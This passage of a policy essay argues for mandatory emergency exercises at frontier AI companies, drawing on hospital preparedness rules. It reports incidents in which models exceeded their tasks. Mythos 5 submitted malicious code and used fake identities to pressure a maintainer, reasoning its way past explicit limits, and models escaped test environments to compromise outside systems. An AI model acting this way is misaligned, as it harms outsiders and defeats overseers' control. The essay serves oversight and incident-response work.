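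A European incident report is therefore much more like an after-action report than a Californian one is. But a company has to write it only after something has gone badly wrong, while a hospital has to write an analysis after exercises as well as real emergencies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
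| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Extra duties for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | No revenue threshold |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
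| Emergency exercises | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three laws require or encourage companies to test their models, but testing a model is different from running an emergency exercise. A model test might show that a model can help someone break into a power company's computers. An emergency exercise would start with the news, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, that someone has done this, and would show whether anyone at the AI company has the authority to shut off the model's access and knows how.

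### Proposals in Washington

Members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals by early December 2026, but none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring companies to get approval for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. These central provisions concern what a model can do and whether the company may release it. They would not by themselves require staff to rehearse an emergency, although evaluators inside a company would be well placed to observe any exercise it held.

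*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the field as a whole. Exercises are not among the five, though an auditor could reasonably ask about them.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. The hospital experience suggests that if the auditors only collect documents, they will have the same trouble as the state surveyors who couldn't tell a good emergency plan from a bad one.

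### What companies and governments have rehearsed voluntarily

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 policy on severe risks, recommended safety drills at least once a year so that staff would have a practised response to a fast-moving emergency. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it would write procedures for pausing training, for a security breach involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and for severe weaknesses in a released model. It would then run exercises to make sure it was ready. Google DeepMind took a different approach in its Frontier Safety Framework, which centres on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one should trigger.

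Those promises to hold exercises were better than nothing, but they were weak. Neither required the company to publish results, so outsiders could not tell how hard an exercise was or whether it had happened. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, which they could do without anyone's permission. Anthropic says it now also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which covers how it responds to safety incidents.

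The US government has run exercises with AI companies too. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The participants discussed how they would share information and work together after a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second tabletop exercise that September, set in the financial sector, and used the lessons from both in an information-sharing playbook it published in January 2025.

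This is roughly how HSEEP is supposed to work, with each exercise leading to a better procedure. But the tabletops were voluntary and mainly about cybersecurity cooperation. A company would have learned little from them about how to stop one of its own models from misbehaving. They also took place before AI agents could work for days on their own, so a company that took part in 2024 now faces risks it didn't have then.

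Amodei notes that the White House has more recently taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American chemical plants must call every contact in their emergency plans once a year, and officials could test the hotline the same way in an afternoon.

### The UK test incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In late July 2026 it was running a hacking challenge on simulated networks. To see the most the models could do, it had switched off their usual cyber safeguards and given them internet access.

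UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

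AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it. The team detected it through general network monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

An exercise could have found that gap beforehand. Someone could have sent harmless data out of a test system, as a misbehaving model might, and timed how long a colleague took to ask about it.

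Anthropic probably would not have had to report this incident under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and AISI found no major damage. One could argue that the fourth category applies because the model was deceptive, but it deceived outsiders rather than Anthropic, and AISI had turned the relevant safeguards off. AISI published its account anyway, a week after the discovery.

### From incident report to corrections

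AISI's report explained why things went wrong, as a good after-action report should. It listed open internet access, a lack of live monitoring, and no instruction against targeting outsiders. AISI also admitted that a faulty prompt had led the model, in some runs, to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. It didn't use this as an excuse, since the model had also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

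AISI then promised three corrections: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. Its public report gave no owner or date for any of them, so the improvement plan was incomplete by HSEEP's standard. But AISI had stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and would not restart them until it had made the changes. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made them and could resume most evaluation work.

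That condition was probably more useful than a deadline, because AISI could not do some of its most important work until it had fixed the problem. A hospital, by contrast, can keep treating patients while the spare batteries stay in the locked cupboard.

Anthropic found three other incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during outside tests, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

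OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Pausing was one of the scenarios in Anthropic's 2024 policy, and both companies have now practised it under real conditions. Anthropic's account of its pause mentions no earlier rehearsal.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Testers should by default seal the test environment off from the internet, confirm that the challenge can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and watch each run live. Anthropic can insist on these rules because it controls access to its models, much as a stock exchange can require its members to take part in a test.

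One of the rules resembles a drill. Before an evaluation, testers should have the model try to break out of its environment while people watch closely. This is a sensible check, but it mainly tests containment, not whether staff respond properly to an alarm. Anthropic had reason to worry about staff responses because it found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for too long.

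### Why did the model do it?

AISI and Anthropic published longer analyses on 23 October. AISI's analysis focused on why the model had ignored the limits of its task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises that analysis, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full experiments.

During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether that was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

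After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

This is strong evidence that better information alone would not have prevented the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour "motivated reasoning" because it kept finding bad arguments for the conclusion that let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants.

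Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. In 100 new simulated scenarios, six of eight models at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Newer Anthropic models did so less often, but they were more likely to notice they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had really improved.

The researchers suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching convenient conclusions, but they could not confirm this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic reported suggestive evidence in August, after deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that flawed training environments may have contributed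 to the July incidents but were not the only cause.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one run in depth and then turns to the other eight in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task.

The analysis of causes in this work is far better than in the health care after-action reports, which often failed to identify a root cause. AI companies and their testers can replay an emergency 25 times with one detail changed, at least for the part that involves the model. Few hospitals could do this, and it would be a waste for AI companies not to use that advantage.

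### Who reviewed the reviewers?

AISI had designed the evaluation that went wrong, and Anthropic had trained the model, so each was partly reviewing its own mistakes. Both were fairly candid about them. But Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings as they went. Unlike NRC inspectors at a nuclear plant, they did not keep their findings separate, so nobody can tell what either would have missed alone.

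METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may provide a more detached view. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement for its other July incidents that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. This is more scrutiny than a hospital's own analysis normally gets, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic agreed the terms with the organisation that would investigate it.

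The corrections that AISI and Anthropic announced in August did not include rehearsing how staff would handle the next incident. AISI now has live monitoring, and Anthropic has a monitor that alerts a human. Under HSEEP, the next step would be to trigger one of those alarms without warning, preferably at night, and time how long someone takes to act.

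## Could a regulator impose exercises on frontier AI companies in the same way?

A regulator could make frontier AI companies hold exercises, but it would probably need a new law because, unlike most hospitals, the companies don't depend on a public programme for their income. The exercises would be easier to check than those in health care, since a few observers could watch every one, but harder to design, because nobody has settled how a company should respond when one of its models misbehaves or is stolen. Several researchers have called for exercises, as did Microsoft in December 2026, but lawmakers have concentrated on testing models and on the power to shut them down.

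### Who wants AI companies to rehearse?

The most direct recommendation comes from a report by the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). Somani, Friedman and colleagues studied situations in which people fail to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own, with potentially catastrophic results. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, which set out whom to tell and who decides as a situation gets worse, and hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work. They address this advice to the companies, but suggest that governments consider making incident reporting a legal duty.

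Companies know from ordinary cybersecurity practice how to handle a data leak, but they have no established way to handle a stolen model or one that acts against its developer's intentions, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). This research agenda calls for tabletop and operational exercises on such events. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) points to a similar gap in research, which deals almost exclusively with preventing a loss of control rather than managing one.

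Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to set up exercises for severe incidents, after-action plans and protected ways to share near misses. It also calls for joint exercises between countries. The paper asks governments to take the lead, so it is unclear how much of this Microsoft would accept as a duty on companies like itself.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, and would then verify that it had complied. But the bill does not require companies to practise, so their first full test of these measures could come in a real emergency. In November 2026, California also recommended "verified" shutdown protocols and a power to order an immediate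 shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An exercise would be an obvious way to verify such a protocol.

The best argument for exercises is that emergencies force people to use powers and tools they rarely use otherwise. Officials experienced some of this in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict an Anthropic model. LawAI, a legal research organisation, takes no position on whether the restriction was wise, but argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes.

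Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in three tabletop exercises about criminals using a fictional AI model for cyber-attacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

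Supporters also have a good reason to want a legal duty, because a company can reorganise its preparedness team whenever it likes. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

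Evidence from hospitals supports this case only indirectly, since nobody has tested whether mandatory exercises make AI companies respond better. Health care exercises have repeatedly exposed practical faults that reading the plan would not have revealed, such as the hospital reporting website that failed in California's 2010 exercise. It is reasonable to expect the same at an AI company, where staff also depend on alarms, telephone numbers and other people's authority.

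### The case against

Opponents mostly object to AI regulation in general, of which exercises would be a small part. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* supports regulating the most serious risks but warns against unnecessary barriers for startups and against locking "today's industry structure into law".

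The cost would be modest for a large company. If 60 employees each spent eight hours on an exercise, at $300 an hour, their time would cost $144,000. If planning and analysis cost five times as much as staff time, two exercises a year would cost about $1.7 million in total, or roughly a third of 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The cost would be a much larger share of a startup's revenue, which is a reason to exempt startups.

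Exercises would take up engineers' attention, which is scarcer than money, and those engineers may be the same people who build the safeguards. A fixed duty could also make them rehearse for the wrong thing. A rule written in 2023 might well have concentrated on chatbots that give dangerous advice, but by 2026 companies needed to rehearse for agents that break into other firms' systems. This is a strong argument against writing scenarios into law, but a weaker one against requiring exercises and updating the scenarios.

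A drill that switched off a company's main product could also interrupt services that people need. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the shutdown bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that rely on the models. However, a company could practise on a test copy or a research task instead, just as nuclear operators hold exercises without shutting down a reactor.

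The hardest objection to mandatory AI exercises is that CMS has enforced its hospital rule for nine years and nobody has shown that it makes patients safer. Opponents can fairly ask why a regulator should expect better results in an industry it understands less well. The evidence doesn't show that exercises fail either, since the main studies didn't measure them separately. But the lack of evidence is a good reason not to copy the CMS rule as it stands, and to require records that would show whether the exercises work.

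A modest exercise requirement is more likely to pass than an ambitious one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of American and foreign AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised exercises in the past, so lawmakers could present a requirement as something the industry had already accepted.

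### What would take the place of Medicare?

CMS rarely has to force a hospital to do anything, because few hospitals can manage without Medicare. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is a government contract. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts, so the contracts matter to them. European officials in the RAND exercises also saw procurement and public funding as ways to get more information from developers.

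But federal AI contracts look small next to the revenue of the companies involved. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for stricter federal oversight. The Kill Switch bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their AI systems, and a company of that size could give up its share of the $200 million and carry on. Other agencies buy AI too, and spending may have grown, but procurement would probably work better as a quick way to start than as the main source of pressure.

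Licensing would be far stronger. In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. If companies needed approval to release a model, the regulator could ask for evidence of a recent exercise. But refusing a licence over a late after-action report would be so harsh that companies might not believe the threat. CMS has the same difficulty with expelling a hospital over a missing exercise record.

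Liability gives companies some reason to run exercises, since a company that had never rehearsed might find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful. But a lawsuit normally follows harm, and an exercise is meant to find weaknesses before harm occurs.

For AI companies, a direct legal duty with daily fines seems the best substitute for the threat of losing a Medicare agreement. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company could pay up to $2 million for each day of a violation and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If the lower rate applied to exercises, a company 90 days late could owe up to $180 million, though the regulator could ask for far less. A fine that grows with the delay would also provide an intermediate penalty, which hospitals largely lack between a plan of correction and the loss of their Medicare agreement.

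### Ten companies instead of 70,000 providers

The NRC budgets up to 85 hours for inspecting one exercise at a nuclear plant. If CMS spent that long on one exercise a year at each of the 70,000 providers it regulates, it would need about six million hours, or more than 3,000 full-time inspectors. Inspecting two exercises a year at each of ten AI companies would take 1,700 hours, about one inspector's working year. An AI regulator would want a larger team with a mix of skills, but it could inspect each exercise as it happened rather than rely on reading records afterwards.

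Having so few frontier companies also has drawbacks. The same few observers would meet the same few security teams every year and might become reluctant to embarrass them. Researchers would have too few companies to make the statistical comparisons they have made between nursing homes, although they could study each exercise much more closely.

### Rehearsing for events that have hardly happened

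Planners at the small hospital in the earlier example know what a tornado does, but planners at an AI company have to imagine a catastrophe caused by the company's own model, because no AI company has had one.

Frontier AI companies do have a growing record of smaller incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents had been communicating with one another beforehand. A realistic exercise scenario should therefore involve more than one agent. In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026,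 *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California's government counts "dozens" of recent cases in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

Planners can base a scenario on one of these incidents and make it more severe. For events without precedent, they could borrow a method from insurance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for severe AI risks. Planners could also draw scenarios from hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces how failures of control could lead to losses, and suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for tabletop exercises.

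Sharing scenarios would also help with a weakness in the hospital rule. CMS lets each hospital rank its own hazards, and surveyors are not expected to second-guess the ranking. A regulator with scenarios from ten AI companies could test a company on one it had overlooked.

### Response plans that nobody has settled

A nurse who smells smoke knows roughly what to do, but an AI engineer who sees an agent contacting an unfamiliar system may not know whether to stop that one task, every copy of the model or the whole training run. Somani and colleagues found that companies' published frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

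Lawmakers have started to write such thresholds, but only for the worst cases. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a "present or impending catastrophic risk" triggers an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It could be hard to tell whether a situation had reached that point, especially in the middle of the night with incomplete logs.

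Many existing plans also cover how to detect an emergency but not what staff should do once it begins. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests treating tests for dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards a company plans for each result, as part of the first two phases of emergency response, which are preparing for an emergency and watching for one.

The lack of settled plans makes exercises harder to grade, because observers have no standard to judge a company against, but it also makes them more useful. Three of the four Swiss hospital pharmacies that rehearsed a disaster had no plan until their first exercise led them to write one. For the first year or two, a regulator would do best to use AI exercises mainly to find out what a good plan needs, and to add targets once it had results to base them on.

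### Partners, inspectors and secrets

A hospital's partners are mostly nearby and willing, but an AI company may need to involve its cloud provider, a data centre operator, a network company and whoever owns the system its model has attacked, and some of them may be in other countries. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI system. It criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. An exercise that included the relevant companies would quickly expose that gap.

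AI companies have no equivalent of a health care coalition to bring these partners together. They could write contracts that require cloud providers to take part, much as a stock exchange can make its members join a test. But they couldn't require this of a future victim, so the regulator would have to recruit volunteers to play that part.

AI regulators face a shortage of expert inspectors that would be familiar to CMS. The European officials in RAND's exercises had no trustworthy way to assess the fictional model and had to rely on what its developer told them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. California has chosen private verifiers, and its recent laws create a framework for independent organisations to assess models and a state registry of AI auditors.

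Private verifiers could repeat a weakness of hospital accreditation, in which the hospital pays the organisation that inspects it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a partial solution: developers would choose accredited verifiers for some work, but the government would assign others to audit them. Exercises also require less expertise than model evaluations. An observer who doesn't understand how the model works can still time a company's response to an alarm. Judging whether the scenario was difficult enough does require an expert, but a few experts would be enough for ten companies.

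Confidentiality is a more serious problem for frontier AI companies than for hospitals. From an honest after-action report, a thief could learn which alarm nobody answers at night, and a competitor could learn how the company trains its models. The Kill Switch bill would exempt what companies submit from freedom of information laws. ARI proposes confidential filings and a yearly report that combines the results. With ten companies, though, readers might guess which one had the failure behind a combined figure.

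Complete secrecy would be worse, because the public could not tell whether anyone had held a serious exercise. The NRC handles a similar conflict by reporting its security exercises in classified and unclassified versions. RAND has also published lessons from an AI emergency exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Publishing was easier in that case because the exercise did not test any company's real defences.

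### How quickly would a yearly exercise go out of date?

The tornado a hospital rehearses for changes little from one year to the next, but an AI company may replace its model, its monitoring and half the team in that time. A successful exercise in January could therefore be weak evidence of the company's readiness in September.

More frequent exercises would help, but they would take a lot of staff time in months when nothing had changed. A regulator would do better to require some exercises after material changes. ARI already proposes a similar trigger for disclosures, under which developers would report how far they have automated AI research every quarter and again after any material change.

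### An illustrative requirement

The clauses below are an illustration, not an existing proposal. The deadlines are guesses that a regulator would have to adjust. Each clause addresses a weakness in the hospital regime.

| Clause | Illustrative requirement | Weakness in the hospital regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Coverage follows public payment, so most assisted-living homes escape, while small hospitals owe nearly as much work as large ones |
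| Which exercises | Each year, one unannounced real-time exercise in stopping a model and one discussion exercise with outside partners. One more real-time exercise within 60 days of a major change in models or safeguards | A hospital can choose an easy scenario, announce the date and use a tabletop for half of its exercises |
| Who observes | Observers whom the regulator assigns and pays, and who record their findings before they see the company's | Surveyors read records long afterwards, and accreditors charge the hospitals they inspect |
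| What the company reports | A full after-action report to the regulator within 60 days, with a timeline and root causes, and a short public summary | Hospitals don't have to send their analyses to anyone or look for root causes |
| Corrections | An owner and a date for each, within 30 days for serious weaknesses and 180 for others, followed by a repeat test | Hospitals revise their plans "as needed" and may leave other faults alone |
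| Real incidents | An incident replaces only the parts of an exercise that it tested, and never in two consecutive years | A hospital that activates its plan every year can avoid full-scale exercises indefinitely |
| Penalties | Daily fines for missing an exercise, hiding a weakness or missing a correction date, but none for performing badly | CMS has little between a plan of correction and the end of Medicare payment |

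The thresholds for coverage come from a proposal for mandatory safety testing that Anthropic published in June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported. The alternative threshold, based on research spending, would cover a company that sells little but trains powerful models. The Kill Switch bill could miss such a company because it covers only firms that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million from it. A regulator could still ask smaller developers to telephone every emergency contact once a year, as chemical plants do, which would take an afternoon.

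For the unannounced exercise, the regulator would choose the scenario from a list drawn from all the companies' hazard analyses and recent incidents. The company would know that an exercise was coming that year, but not its date or subject. This is not an extreme idea, since nursing homes already have to hold unannounced drills for their staff. A small group inside the company would need to know in advance, so that they could stop staff from responding to the false alarm with real, damaging action.

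Observers would keep their findings to themselves until the company had finished its own critique, as NRC inspectors do. The public summary would contain the date, the type of scenario, the number of weaknesses and the number of overdue corrections, but no detail that could help an attacker.

For the most serious weaknesses, a deadline for fixing them may not be enough. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted outsiders during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026, the institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had corrected the weaknesses in its test set-up. A regulator could require a similar pause from a company whose exercise showed that it couldn't stop a model. That would give the company a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly.

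The incident clause depends on how "incident" is defined. The Kill Switch bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could cover the attack OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The exclusion arguably stopped applying once the models left the controlled environment, but a regulator shouldn't have to win that argument. The illustrative clause would count any event in which a model affected systems or people outside the test.

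Fining companies for poor performance would probably be a mistake, because they would push for easy scenarios and their staff would hide errors. A company that did very badly would instead have to repeat the exercise, which is unpleasant enough to serve as a penalty.

### An AI agent goes beyond its task

A hypothetical covered company has several copies of an AI agent working on internal research. The regulator tests how staff respond when an agent acts outside its instructions. Everything in the exercise is simulated except the people, the telephones and the mechanism for stopping the agents, which staff use on test copies.

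| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The observers trigger an alert that an agent seems to have contacted another company's systems |
| 02:48 | An engineer answers the alert, which had gone to a team that no longer exists |
| 02:55 | The engineer stops that agent, but doesn't know who may stop the other copies |
| 03:45 | An executive with the authority answers the telephone and gives the order |
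| 03:46 | The other copies stop |
| 05:20 | Staff reach the security team at the other company, after a long search for a contact |

The company needed 96 minutes to stop every copy, of which the technology took less than one. OpenAI has given a figure for that technical step. It described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, and can stop the output of models in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is fast if it works under pressure, which an exercise could test, but it excludes the time before someone gives the order.

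The company then writes its critique. It identifies the misdirected alert and the missing contact, but concludes that the approval process worked because the executive did answer. The observers then reveal that they had recorded the 50-minute wait as the most serious weakness. The company must explain why it missed this weakness and correct it within 30 days. It gives the engineer on duty authority to stop every copy without asking anyone.

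Two months later, the observers trigger another alert, on a Sunday afternoon with a different engineer on duty. All the copies stop after 14 minutes. The regulator marks the correction as complete, and the public summary for the year lists three weaknesses, with no corrections overdue.

Under rules like those for hospitals, the same company could have held a tabletop exercise with the executive in the room. If someone had asked who could stop the other copies, the executive would have answered, and nobody would have learned about the 50 minutes.

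Suppose a real agent exceeds its limits the following spring and staff stop it in 20 minutes. The company analyses the incident as it would an exercise. If the observers agree that it tested the alarm, the decision and the shutdown, the incident replaces that year's real-time exercise. The company must still hold the discussion exercise.

The regulator picks stolen model weights for that exercise. Shutting down the company's own copies would not stop the thief from using the stolen one, so participants have to decide whom to warn, what evidence to preserve and what to tell customers. Officials in RAND's European exercises faced a related problem in the second round, when a competitor's equally capable model became freely available and they lost their leverage over the first developer. A company that has rehearsed only a shutdown would be poorly prepared for either case.

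### Would it still be paper compliance?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect the exercises to become mere paperwork. AI companies employ able people who are good at meeting targets, and they already write many safety documents, so an after-action report could easily become another file that nobody reads. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training, though it concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

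The illustrative requirement makes this less likely, because the regulator would have its own record of each exercise, whereas a hospital's surveyor sees only what the hospital wrote. An observer present at 02:48 wouldn't need to rely on the company's account of when the engineer answered, and a repeat test would show whether the company had made the correction in its improvement plan.

But companies could adapt. They might keep their best-drilled engineers on duty in the months when they expected a visit, or buy a system that answers alarms within seconds but does nothing else. Observers might tire of arguing and accept an easier scenario each year. After a few years of good results, the regulator could decide to let companies run the exercises themselves, as the NRC has with its security exercises.

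Damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). If so, the regulator will soon be able to compare how companies perform in exercises with how they perform in real incidents, a check that would be hard to game. If a company stops a model in ten minutes when observers are present but takes six hours when they are not, it has learned little beyond how to pass exercises. CMS can't make this comparison for hospitals because it collects neither the results of their exercises nor their analyses of real emergencies.
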